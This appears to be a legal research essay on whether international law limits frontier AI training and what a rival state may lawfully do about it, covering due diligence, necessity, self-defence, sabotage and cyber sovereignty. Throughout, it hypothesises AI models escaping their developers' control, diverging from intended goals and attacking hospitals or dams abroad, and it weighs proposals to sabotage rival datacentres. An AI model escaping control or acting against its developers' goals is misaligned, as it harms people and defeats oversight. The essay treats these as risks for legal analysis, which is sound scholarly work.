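An exclusion from a treaty's scope normally means only that the treaty does not deal with the matter. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems, and State A might again argue that governments considered this research and chose to leave it free. But a state can respect the convention and also take care not to harm its neighbours. State A would need a text saying that the parties may do such research whatever other rules provide, and the convention contains no such text.

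The climate treaties also help a government show that it has met its customary duty. The Court said that a state that complies with them fully and in good faith is probably meeting most of that duty, while a state that stays outside them and does not co-operate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies are adequate. No AI treaty does this, so State A and State B have no agreed set of measures for judging whether State A has done enough.

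### Mayer's criticism of the climate opinion

This lack of a clear measure is a problem even for climate change. In *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, Mayer (2026) argues that the Court gave little guidance on what the duty requires or how a judge could tell whether a state has met it. Under the Court's opinion, compliance "should be determined objectively", but it also depends on what is reasonable in a state's particular circumstances. Mayer worries that governments will use such general statements to support opposite positions.

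In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court avoided the problem by choosing a number, requiring the Netherlands to cut its emissions by 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. Few courts have followed it. Judge Georg Nolte wrote in a declaration attached to the climate opinion that judges could not derive fixed targets from the customary duty alone without making climate policy themselves. The same objection would defeat an attempt to derive a compute ceiling of 10^24 FLOP from the duty to prevent harm.

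Mayer thinks the opinion hints at another method, in which a court looks at several signs of whether a state is making a serious effort. These include whether the state has set goals and adopted policies that could achieve them, whether it requires impact assessments, and whether it follows accepted standards, including non-binding ones. Repeated failures would create a rebuttable presumption that the state is not exercising due diligence. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned in a similar way in 2024, when it found critical gaps in Switzerland's climate policy.

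Mayer's method would suit AI better than a numerical limit, because a court can check whether State A has a regulator or requires safety tests without deciding how large a model may be. It would also let State B cite the inconsistency if State A's government announced that no developer could proceed past a certain danger level without approval and then ignored its own rule. But the method favours State A if it has a respectable system on paper, since the judges would hesitate to second-guess each decision made under that system.

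### A lawful activity and a careless host

In 2001, the International Law Commission completed both its articles on state responsibility and a separate set on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Neither set is a treaty. The articles on prevention cover activities "not prohibited by international law" that risk causing significant harm in other countries through their physical consequences.

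A state can break the law over an activity that the law does not prohibit, because the activity and the state's supervision of it are separate conduct. A government may lawfully host a chemical plant but violate its duty to its neighbours by never inspecting the plant. The Commission says in its commentary that such a failure does not imply that the activity itself is prohibited.

State A could therefore be right that no rule forbids its company to train the model, and State B could also be right that State A broke the law by letting the company go ahead without any assessment of the danger. The presumption in *Lotus* applies only to the first claim. To remedy the breach, State A would normally have to start supervising the training properly, as Canada had to control the smelter, but would not have to end it.

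In an extreme case, the duty could have the effect of a ban on a particular run. If the run carried a serious risk of catastrophe and no available precaution would reduce it enough, the only careful decision might be to refuse permission. State B would have to prove both the risk and the lack of adequate precautions, and no tribunal closed a plant on such grounds in either Trail Smelter or Pulp Mills.

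### Can State A be in breach before anything goes wrong?

State B wants to act before a model escapes, so it needs to know whether a state can breach the duty before harm occurs. In *'Handle with Care'*, a chapter on due diligence and AI written in 2021, Coco and Dias (2024) think a state breaches the duty only after harm occurs and the state fails to compensate the victim. On the related Corfu Channel duty, they cite the ICJ's 2007 judgment in the Bosnian genocide case, under which a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place.

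Jutta Brunnée, a law professor at the University of Toronto, argues the opposite in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). She reasons that because the rule exists to prevent harm, it would make little sense to wait for harm before finding a breach. She relies on paragraphs 427 and 433 of the climate opinion, where the Court said that a failure to take appropriate action may be wrongful "whether that act causes harm or not". A state would need to prove harm only if it wanted compensation.

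The opinion is newer than the chapter and deals with this duty directly, so Brunnée's view is now the better one. That view is still not fully tested, because the Court had already found that greenhouse gases were causing significant harm and was not dealing with harm that might never happen.

Before any accident, State B's safest claim is that State A failed to assess the risk. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the effects of a road it was building along the San Juan River, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant damage. If State A let a dangerous training run begin without any assessment, State B could make a similar claim as soon as the run began.

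### Does harm from an AI model count?

The harder problem is whether AI creates the kind of risk the duty covers. The climate opinion concerns the environment, and a model that shut down State B's hospitals would not damage the environment in the ordinary sense. But the Trail Smelter tribunal also mentioned injury to property and persons. According to the Commission's commentary, which Coco and Dias quote, the relevant harm includes real damage to human health, industry or property. The duty therefore protects hospitals and factories.

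The Commission's requirement of "physical consequences" is more difficult. The Commission added this limit to keep the subject manageable and to exclude harm caused by things like a state's monetary policy. The consequences must result from a physical quality of the activity. In the commentary's example of stockpiled weapons, the risk that they will explode by accident is a physical consequence of storing them, but the risk that their owner will use them in a war is not.

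This example shows that the duty to prevent harm is much better suited to complaints about safety than to complaints about the balance of power. If State B fears that State A's model will escape its developers' control, it can compare the training run to a badly kept ammunition depot. The duty does not help if State B fears that State A will use the model to gain decisive power, because that would be a deliberate act rather than an accident in the datacentre.

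Even the comparison with a depot is imperfect, because an explosion crosses a border as blast and fire, while an escaped model would cross it as data. State B could answer that a datacentre is a physical installation and that the damage might also be physical, for instance if the model disabled a dam's controls or a hospital's electricity. State A could reply that the harm would come from what the software did on foreign computers, not from any physical property of the datacentre. The Commission did not have to consider such a case in 2001, and no international court has decided one since.

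If the model emptied bank accounts or copied private files, the Commission's articles would fit less well, because nothing physical would happen in State B. Coco and Dias argue that the customary duty is wider than the articles and covers at least some non-physical harm. They point to cases in which states have recognised lost revenue, the cost of relocating people, and anxiety about nuclear damage. These examples are not very close, because people who feared or fled a nuclear accident were still reacting to a physical danger. They also cite Robert Quentin-Baxter, an early special rapporteur on the topic, who denied that anyone intended to limit the topic to ecological questions. But he was describing activities involving physical uses of territory, so his remark extends the topic beyond ecology without removing the physical link.

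The Corfu Channel duty avoids this problem because it concerns acts contrary to another state's rights, whether or not they cause physical damage. Finland, France and the Netherlands have said that due diligence applies to cyber operations. In 2015, however, a group of UN experts listed a similar commitment among voluntary norms. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace, and Israel has expressed similar doubts.

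State B's case is therefore strongest if it fears an accidental loss of control that leads to deaths or physical damage. Its case is weaker for purely financial or informational harm, because it would be relying on a disputed rule about cyberspace. Either argument is better founded than a claim that international law forbids State A from becoming too powerful.

### The parallel with cooling the planet

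Solar geoengineering raises many of the same questions. It involves reflecting sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles from aircraft into the stratosphere. A single country could try it, the effects would reach every other country, and no treaty deals specifically with it. Possible side effects include changes to monsoons and damage to the ozone layer. If a country stopped spraying after some decades, temperatures could rise quickly.

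Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, criticises the common assumption that states are free to develop these techniques until they agree on a treaty. She argues that the customary duty of prevention already binds every state and imposes limits before any damage occurs. Under the most ambitious interpretation, the duty would require states to give up a technology that could not be used without significant harm to others. She compares this with existing bans on chemical weapons and ozone-depleting substances.

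Those bans came from treaties, which weakens the comparison. Sulyok also acknowledged in May 2025 that no judgment had yet found a breach of the preventive side of the duty where no material harm had occurred. The climate opinion gave her position more support two months later, but it was only advisory.

The parallel helps State B mainly by showing that a technology can be new, unregulated by treaty and still subject to limits. It also helps explain why timing matters, because a state may not owe the same care for research as for deployment, a question Sulyok treats as open. For geoengineering, the distinction is fairly clear, because a computer simulation cannot change the weather and a small test would change it only slightly. AI training is harder to classify as mere research, since a model with access to tools or the internet could do damage before anyone releases it.

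The parallel with geoengineering fails where State B most needs it. Putting particles in the stratosphere has physical effects through a physical cause, so it easily meets the Commission's test. It would also change other countries' weather even if everything went as planned, so a government doing it could hardly deny that the project was meant to have effects abroad. An AI developer plans to keep control of its model, so State B has to prove a risk that this plan will fail.

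### Coco and Dias on knowledge and care

Coco and Dias apply the Corfu Channel duty and the duty to prevent harm directly to AI. They argue that a state cannot excuse itself by saying AI is unpredictable, because the unpredictability is well known and is itself a reason for care. If companies in State A used facial recognition on ethnic groups in State B that the software had never been trained to recognise, they think State A should have known that the system could violate those people's rights.

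Under the precautions the chapter proposes, a careful state would require assessments at every stage from an AI system's conception to its use, and would have independent experts audit the system. Developers would build in ways for people to override it or switch it off. Human supervisors would need training, because people tend to defer to machines. The chapter also proposes that states share information about risks and support research into them.

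The best objection is that knowing AI can fail is too general to count as knowing of a particular danger. In Corfu Channel, the ICJ refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because it controlled the waters. It examined evidence about that minefield, including whether Albanian lookouts could have seen anyone laying it. If awareness of AI's unreliability were enough, a state would be on notice about every chatbot and translation program on its territory. Coco and Dias partly avoid this objection because they say the duty to prevent harm depends on risk rather than knowledge, but State B would still have to identify a significant risk from a particular kind of system.

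The list is also more of a proposal than a statement of what customary international law requires. States have accepted a general duty to take reasonable care, but few have accepted a legal duty to have independent experts audit AI models. A court would probably treat the listed measures as examples of what a careful government might do.

### Precaution and the right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) goes further, arguing that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. This argument does not depend on harm crossing a border. It starts from the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. The legal status of that principle is disputed, so the argument would be weak if it rested on precaution alone.

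Some of the general duties that could limit AI development come from the right to life in human rights law. A state must not kill people arbitrarily, and it also has a positive duty to protect them from other people and from natural dangers. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2019 that this duty extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, and that a state can violate it even if nobody dies. In a case brought by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, the committee considered the danger from rising seas ten to fifteen years in the future. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes, and expects governments to regulate how they are licensed, operated and supervised.

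Druzin and colleagues conclude that a state must do the same for AI, whether a ministry or a company is building it. This route has a practical advantage because human rights courts and committees can already hear complaints. It also avoids the question of physical consequences, since a threat to life counts whatever its cause.

The argument is weakest on evidence. In the waste and reservoir cases, everyone understood how the danger could kill people, and the uncertainty was about whether and when it would. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists disagree about whether AI poses a threat of extinction at all. In *Osman* (1998), the European Court also used a narrower test, which asks whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to life. Druzin and colleagues answer that the test came from a case about police protecting particular people, and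 that courts have been more flexible about dangers to the public. They are right about the distinction, but a court could accept it and still refuse to extend the duty to a threat that many experts consider speculative.

Another objection is that the people State B wants to protect live outside State A. Druzin and colleagues cite the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which said in 2017 that a state can owe duties to people abroad who are harmed by activities on its territory. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it rejected claims by young people in Portugal against other countries over climate change. This objection is weaker for extinction than for other harms, because a threat to everyone also threatens people in State A.

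The right to life could also support AI development. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect life, and a government could argue that delaying useful models would cost lives. This argument does not remove the duty to regulate dangerous models, but it makes a court less likely to dictate how strict the rules must be. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open. Even if they are right, State A might comply by adopting a modest licensing system that lets most training continue.

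### What would State A have to do?

If a court accepted that the duty applies, the climate opinion suggests that State A would need a law giving some authority power over frontier training, and staff who understand the models well enough to use that power. Before a dangerous run began, the authority would have to assess what the model might be able to do and how it could escape or cause damage. It would have to repeat the assessment as training revealed new abilities.

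State A would then have to act on the results. It should require the developer to cut the model off from the internet, monitor its actions or protect its weights from theft if the developer could do so at low cost. State A could not rely on the company's assurances alone, because the Court in Pulp Mills expected states to enforce their rules vigilantly as well as adopt them. The Court has said that non-binding norms can be relevant, so a voluntary text such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers might help show what a careful state requires, although it creates no duty by itself.

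Notification would be the most awkward step, because governments will be reluctant to describe their best models to competitors. If the assessment found a risk of significant harm to State B, State A might have to warn its rival and consult it about precautions. The Commission's 2001 articles let a state withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, as long as it co-operates in good faith and shares what it can. State A could probably describe the type of danger and its safeguards without revealing the model's design.

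None of this, including the duty to consult, gives State B a veto. But a wealthy state that hosts leading AI companies would have to do much more than one with a few small laboratories, because its models are more dangerous and it has more means to control them.

### Does State A know about the risk?

State A would have a weak defence under the duty to prevent harm if it argued that it did not know the training run was dangerous. The International Court of Justice said in its climate opinion that whether a significant risk exists is an objective question, so State A's own view of its AI industry would not settle it. Under the Commission's commentary, which Coco and Dias quote, a state is also expected to keep up with technological and scientific developments.

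Scientists and governments have repeatedly warned about AI. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers that Druzin and colleagues cite, more than a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In March 2024 a group of leading scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, called for decisive action to avoid catastrophic outcomes. Many governments had already acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

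These warnings show that experts and officials take the danger seriously, but they do not show that a particular model is dangerous. Technical evidence about how models fail would help State B more. The California court in the Anthropic case accepted as undisputed that language models can diverge from their developers' goals. Such divergence could lead to a loss of control, but it can also be trivial, so State B would still have to show that it could cause significant harm abroad.

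State A could cite several sceptics whose views Druzin and colleagues report. One of them, the legal scholar John McGinnis, argues that there is no consensus that AI poses an existential risk, and that regulation aimed at this risk should wait until regulators know more. When California debated an AI safety bill, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction".

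Disagreement among experts could justify milder rules, but it is a poor reason not to assess the risk at all, because an assessment is how State A would find out whether the sceptics are right about a particular model. A finding that one model is too limited to cause serious harm would also not justify training a much more capable one a year later.

The public warnings probably put a state with a large AI industry on notice that it should investigate, but they do not prove that a particular run carries a significant risk. State B may have trouble getting better evidence from a secret datacentre in another country. The ICJ faced a similar problem in Corfu Channel, where it allowed a state without access to the territory to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

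If State A let its companies train increasingly capable models without requiring any assessment, State B would have a serious argument that State A had breached its duty of care, provided a court accepted that the duty extends to AI. If State A had tested the model, required reasonable safeguards and corrected the faults it found, it would probably have met the duty even if the model later escaped.

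## What may a rival state lawfully do about an AI programme that breaks no rule?

Suppose State A has assessed the danger, required sensible safeguards and joined no treaty that limits training. State B still fears that State A's model will escape or make State A too powerful to resist. If State A has broken no rule, State B cannot take countermeasures. It can still use retorsion or plead necessity, because neither depends on an earlier wrong by State A. It can use force in self-defence only against an armed attack.

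### Countermeasures depend on a real breach

Article 22 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) excuses a breach of an obligation if the breach is a valid countermeasure. Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act, so a sincere belief that the other state has broken the law is not enough. In its commentary, reprinted with later cases in *Countermeasures*, the International Law Commission warns that a state acting on its own assessment "does so at its own risk".

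This rule counted against Mexico after it taxed soft drinks containing sweeteners other than cane sugar. The tax hurt American-owned makers of corn syrup, and one of them, Corn Products, took Mexico to arbitration. Mexico argued that the tax was a countermeasure against American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement. The tribunal rejected this defence in 2008 because it required proof of a breach and could not decide whether the United States, which was not a party to the case, had committed one. State B's defence could fail for the same reason before any tribunal that has no power to judge State A.

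If State B suspended an aviation treaty and a court later found State A's supervision adequate, State B would be in breach. It would owe State A reparation, and State A could take countermeasures of its own.

Paragraph 249 of the Nicaragua judgment also limits who may respond. The International Court of Justice held that even if Nicaragua had supplied arms to rebels in neighbouring countries, only the victims (El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica) could have taken proportionate countermeasures, not the United States as a third state. So if State A's carelessness endangered only State C, State B could not take countermeasures on State C's behalf. The International Law Commission later left some room for doubt, calling the practice of countermeasures by other states "embryonic" and not trying to regulate it. Estonia has since supported collective countermeasures against cyber operations, while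 France has rejected them.

A breach by State A would not permit force either. Article 50 protects several obligations from countermeasures, including the ban on threatening or using force, fundamental human rights and the inviolability of diplomats. The Corfu Channel case involved a similar limit. In November 1946, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers, the Royal Navy swept those waters without Albania's permission. The Court held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Britain was collecting evidence of a real danger that Albania had wrongly left in place. State B would have a weaker justification for entering a datacentre whose owner had followed the law.

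### If State A has only been careless

The answer changes if State A let the training run begin without assessing its risks. State B may then take countermeasures, but only to make State A stop the breach and repair any damage. Under Article 53, State B must end the countermeasures once State A complies. State A could comply by supervising the training properly, so State B could not keep them in place until State A abandoned its programme.

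State B must also, as far as possible, choose measures that it can reverse. A state can resume a suspended treaty within days, but it may be unable to restore a wrecked datacentre or a corrupted model. The Commission says that irreparable damage could amount to punishment, and countermeasures must not be punitive.

The International Court of Justice rejected a countermeasure as disproportionate in *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned much of it. Czechoslovakia repeatedly asked it to resume, then dammed the river on its own territory in October 1992 and took between 80 and 90 per cent of the water for its own use. The Court agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty and that Czechoslovakia had asked it to comply. It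 still found the diversion unlawful, because Czechoslovakia had deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

State B would have a weaker case than Czechoslovakia if State A's failure to assess the run had not yet harmed anyone. But proportionality also depends on the importance of the right at stake. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal ruled on a dispute over France's refusal to let the American airline Pan Am change aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States had responded by moving to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles. This would have cost Air France more than Pan Am had lost, but the tribunal did not find it clearly disproportionate, partly because the principle mattered to American aviation policy generally. State B could argue that a state's duty to protect its neighbours from catastrophe is more important than the aviation rules in that case.

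The aviation case also shows the advantage of responding in the same field. State B could more easily defend suspending an agreement on AI research than one on fishing. Trade is a difficult field to choose because members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must follow its procedure before they retaliate for a breach of its rules. Lawyers disagree about whether a member may suspend those rules in response to a breach of some other obligation.

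Before acting, State B has to call on State A to comply, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. Article 52 lets State B skip the announcement and the offer when it must act urgently to preserve its rights, for example by freezing assets that State A could quickly move, but it must still call on State A to comply. Covert sabotage therefore fits the rules badly, since damage that a government mistakes for a technical fault cannot induce it to fix its regulation. Britain said in 2018 that it is not always obliged to give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion, but a failure to regulate a company is not an intrusion.

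### Unfriendly measures

Retorsion is the easiest response to justify legally. State B may end voluntary aid or research programmes, expel State A's diplomats and refuse visas to its engineers. The Commission also gives embargoes as an example, provided that no obligation to State A forbids them.

The United States had ended economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and, in May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. In the Nicaragua case, Nicaragua argued that these measures together amounted to unlawful intervention. The Court disagreed, so customary law does not generally stop State B from using economic pressure against an AI programme it dislikes. But a treaty can still forbid such pressure. The embargo broke the 1956 friendship treaty, in which the United States had promised to allow the trade.

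An embargo on advanced chips raises the same problem, because WTO rules generally forbid members to ban exports to one another, with an exception for essential security interests. China challenged American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the organisation to judge. But in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over transit, a WTO panel had held that panels may review whether a government meets the conditions of the exception. State B would therefore be unwise to assume that invoking security would prevent a panel from reviewing its embargo.

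The main weakness of retorsion is practical, since it works only if State A needs something that State B can withhold. State A may also respond by withholding something in return or building its own supply.

### Necessity

Necessity looks better suited to State B's problem because it concerns danger rather than fault. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and began to spill its oil. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It did not have to show that Liberia had broken any rule. The British government offered no legal justification, but no state protested, and the International Law Commission (2007), in its yearbook for 2001, cites the incident in support of the plea of necessity.

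The tanker's oil was already in the sea, whereas State B would be acting against a danger from a frontier training run that might never materialise. This matters because Article 25 requires State B to establish objectively that there is a "grave and imminent peril". In the Danube case, Hungary argued that the dams threatened the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain. The Commission allows for some scientific doubt, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

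That evidence would be hard to collect. *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's critique of the sabotage-based deterrence proposal, points out that developers themselves struggle to predict how capable a new model will be, and that its abilities can grow after training. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge this from a distance. The paper suggests drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres, because rivals can see these more easily. State B could then prove more easily that State A had crossed the line, but the peril would be further away and so harder to call imminent.

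The plea also fails if State B had another lawful way to protect itself, even an expensive or inconvenient one. State A would ask why State B had not tried negotiation, a chip embargo or the Security Council first. It could add that sabotage would not have worked, since MIRI expects most such attacks to delay a programme rather than stop it. State B might reply that a delay would give the two governments time to agree on safeguards, but it would then have to explain why they could not have talked without the sabotage.

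The leading AI powers face a further obstacle, because a state cannot plead necessity if it substantially contributed to the situation. The Court applied this rule against Hungary. If State B has its own frontier programme and State A is cutting corners to keep up with it, State A can argue that State B helped to create the race. A state with no such programme would have a stronger claim, though probably less ability to act on it.

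The measure must also not seriously impair an essential interest of State A, and State B is not the sole judge of whether these conditions are met. The Commission was cautious because states had abused the plea of necessity. It calls Germany's use of the plea to justify occupying Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914 perhaps the classic case. Under Article 26, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, and the Commission counts the prohibition of aggression as one. It leaves the legality of military action short of aggression to the rules on the use of force. State B therefore could not rely on Article 25 to bomb a datacentre as Britain bombed the tanker.

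Even if the plea succeeded, State B would have to resume its obligations when the danger passed, and it might owe compensation for the damage, as Hungary accepted that it would.

A plea of necessity is most plausible after something has gone wrong. Suppose State A's model has escaped and is shutting down hospitals in State B from servers in State A, whose government cannot or will not respond. If State B interfered with those servers without using force, and only as far as needed to stop the attacks, its position would be much closer to Britain's in 1967. A plea made before the model had finished training would be far weaker.

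### Self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think this right begins when an attack is imminent, though others read the text more strictly. Those who accept the wider view often cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces entered American territory and destroyed a ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

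Training a model does not meet that test merely because the model would be useful in a war. Corn and Jensen (2023), in *"Attacking" Big Data*, examine whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI development. Their summary of the chapter, the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, concludes that China's AI work is "extremely unlikely" to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, and that in most cases it is not an unlawful intervention that would permit countermeasures. They reach these conclusions even though they defend a wide freedom to sabotage on other grounds.

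In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) take the opposite view of the most extreme case. They write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and they describe sabotage in response as self-defence. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could disable its rivals' nuclear deterrents, so a rival that waited for an attack would act too late.

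Some lawyers consider whether a state has a last chance to act when they judge whether an attack is imminent. That is a serious consideration, but it concerns when a state may respond to an attack that someone has decided to launch. State B would still need evidence of that decision. Without this requirement, other countries could lawfully have bombed American laboratories in 1945, and State A could lawfully attack State B's datacentres today on the same suspicion.

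Self-defence is an even weaker justification for acting against the risk of an accident, because a government whose model escapes against its wishes has not launched an attack, however much damage the model causes.

### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

States have used force against dangerous technology before. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Israel said it was acting in self-defence because Iraq intended to use the reactor to make bombs. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had visited the site.

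Twelve days later, the UN Security Council condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter in *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*. All fifteen members voted for the resolution, including the United States, Israel's closest ally. The American ambassador explained that her government objected because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left open whether a strike would be lawful after diplomacy had failed. The resolution contains no such reservation.

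State A would quote another paragraph of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which recognises the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states to set up programmes of "technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes. Read literally, "technological" could cover AI, and a right to develop AI would be a strong permission. A court would probably hesitate to infer such a broad right from one word in a text about a reactor. The paragraph also ties the right to the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and governments have agreed on no equivalent aim for AI. Still, the Council declared that Iraq was entitled to redress, so a state that destroys a peaceful programme out of suspicion may have to pay compensation.

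The reaction to the attacks on Iran in 2025 was less united. Israel began striking Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. Israel said it was removing an imminent and existential threat. Its defenders argued that the strikes were also part of an ongoing armed conflict, because Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in 2024. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and stop it from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon.

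Russia, China and many other governments condemned the strikes, while the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The Council adopted no resolution condemning them, but this is weak evidence of legality because the United States could have vetoed one. Still, the episode suggests that some powerful governments now tolerate a broader idea of imminence than the Council accepted in 1981.

Even a lawyer who thought the 2025 strikes on Iran lawful would have trouble using them to justify force against State A. Iran had fired missiles at Israel, supported armed groups that fought Israel, and enriched uranium well beyond what power stations need. The day before the first strikes, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The breach did not itself permit force, but it meant other governments had a finding from an impartial body. State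 A has attacked nobody, and no agency has the authority to inspect its models.

### Can State B rely on Lotus too?

If these grounds fail, State B might argue, as State A does, that the Lotus presumption permits what no rule forbids, and that no treaty forbids covert cyber interference with a foreign AI programme. Corn and Jensen reason in much this way, though they do not advocate such operations. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself and compare it to espionage. They conclude that international law would not bar a carefully limited operation that amounted to neither force nor coercive intervention.

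The Lotus judgment is poor authority for acting against such a programme inside another state's territory, because it bars a state from exercising its power there without a permissive rule.

State B could answer that the restriction concerns police and courts, and that an intelligence agency working remotely does not enforce any law. This is a reasonable reading, since the judgment is about jurisdiction. But if the restriction covers only jurisdiction, the freedom in the same passage probably does too, and State B loses the presumption it wanted to invoke.

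Past acts of sabotage do not show that international law permits sabotage. Corn and Jensen's examples include the 1916 explosion at the Black Tom munitions depot in New York harbour, which German agents caused while the United States was still neutral. A claims commission held Germany liable in 1939. The commission applied the treaties that ended the war between the two countries, so its decision does not prove a customary ban, but Germany had spent years denying the act rather than claiming a right to commit it.

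The customary rule of non-intervention limits what State B may do, even if Lotus does not. It forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other may decide freely, such as economic policy. The United States broke this rule by arming the contras to force changes in Nicaragua's policies. If no rule restricts AI development, State A may also decide freely whether to pursue it.

The difficult element is coercion. For Corn and Jensen, it depends on intent, and an operation is more likely to be coercive if State B means to dictate State A's conduct or deprive it of a protected choice. Damage that State A never notices does not put pressure on its government, although State B has arguably taken the choice away by making the programme fail. Sabotage as a deterrent is easier to classify as coercive, because State B would be threatening to harm State A unless it changed its policy. Making that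 threat openly makes it more effective, but also makes it look more like unlawful intervention.

### Is sovereignty a rule in cyberspace?

An operation that is neither forcible nor coercive may still violate State A's sovereignty. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can break or only a principle behind other rules. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three camps.

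France and the 55-member African Union hold that a state breaks the law whenever it accesses computer systems in another state without authorisation, even if it does no damage. On this view, State B would break the law by entering State A's systems, even just to copy a model. Austria moved far towards this view in 2024, when it extended its position to industrial espionage by states.

Most Western governments and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treat sovereignty as a rule but look for harmful effects. The test is whether an operation caused physical damage, made a system stop functioning or interfered with a function that belongs to government. Disabling a datacentre would meet this test. Stealing a copy of a model probably would not, because the original still works. Secretly corrupting a model is harder to classify, since the victim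 may be unable to show any loss of function until much later.

Britain does not accept that customary international law contains a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position. Both have intelligence agencies that operate in foreign networks, and Kurosaki attributes their caution to wanting to remain free to do so. Under the British approach, State B could lawfully enter State A's systems as long as it did not use force, intervene coercively or break some other rule.

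To defend its position, Britain has to explain why computers differ from airspace. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that unauthorised American flights over Nicaragua directly infringed its sovereignty, and did not ask whether the aircraft had damaged anything. Britain can point out that an aircraft physically enters the country and that states have long spied through networks without a settled rule against it. But these points show at most that the law on remote access is unsettled.

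Kurosaki thinks custom is moving towards the stricter view, partly because of AI. Washington and London now describe models and computing centres as strategic assets. If another state stole a leading model from an American AI company, the legal position that protects American intelligence operations abroad would leave the United States with no clear basis for calling the theft a breach, and so none for countermeasures. It would have to rely on retorsion, such as sanctions, or on necessity.

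This gives the United States a good reason to change its position, but it has not yet done so. Export controls and national strategies show that a government values its models, but they don't show that it believes international law protects them. A customary rule would also need support from the states most affected, which include the two that have declined to endorse one. Covert intrusions are weak evidence against a rule. As Kurosaki notes, a state that denies an intrusion does not claim a right to commit it, so the denial does not weaken any existing rule.

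State B should therefore consider State A's view of the law as well as its own. If State A takes the stricter view, it may treat even a harmless intrusion as a breach and respond with countermeasures. It would do so at its own risk, since a court might disagree, but State B would have exposed itself to retaliation over a programme that broke no rule. If State B has itself endorsed the stricter view, State A can cite State B's official statements against it. If State B instead persuades other states that such operations are lawful, its own AI companies lose legal protection against them too.

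### Does deterrence need a legal basis?

Hendrycks and colleagues make a strategic case for deterrence that does not rest on any of these rules. They argue that the threat of sabotage can stabilise competition without lengthy treaty negotiations, because rivals need only recognise that they are vulnerable. MIRI's objections are also strategic. It argues that the red lines are unclear and that rivals may not believe the threats.

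The argument for sabotage becomes a legal one when its advocates say that sabotage would be justified. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt as governments grasp the danger. They compare the threat of sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. States could agree that certain training runs threaten the peace, but a change in what governments find acceptable does not by itself change the law. The ban on force is in the UN Charter and is widely regarded as peremptory, so a few powerful states cannot relax it by themselves. They would have to act openly and claim a legal right, which covert sabotage rules out, and most other states would have to agree.

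States could agree to inspections and penalties by treaty, but the treaty would bind only those that joined. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement. A treaty could not remove a non-member's legal protection against force, so a strike on its territory would still need Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence.
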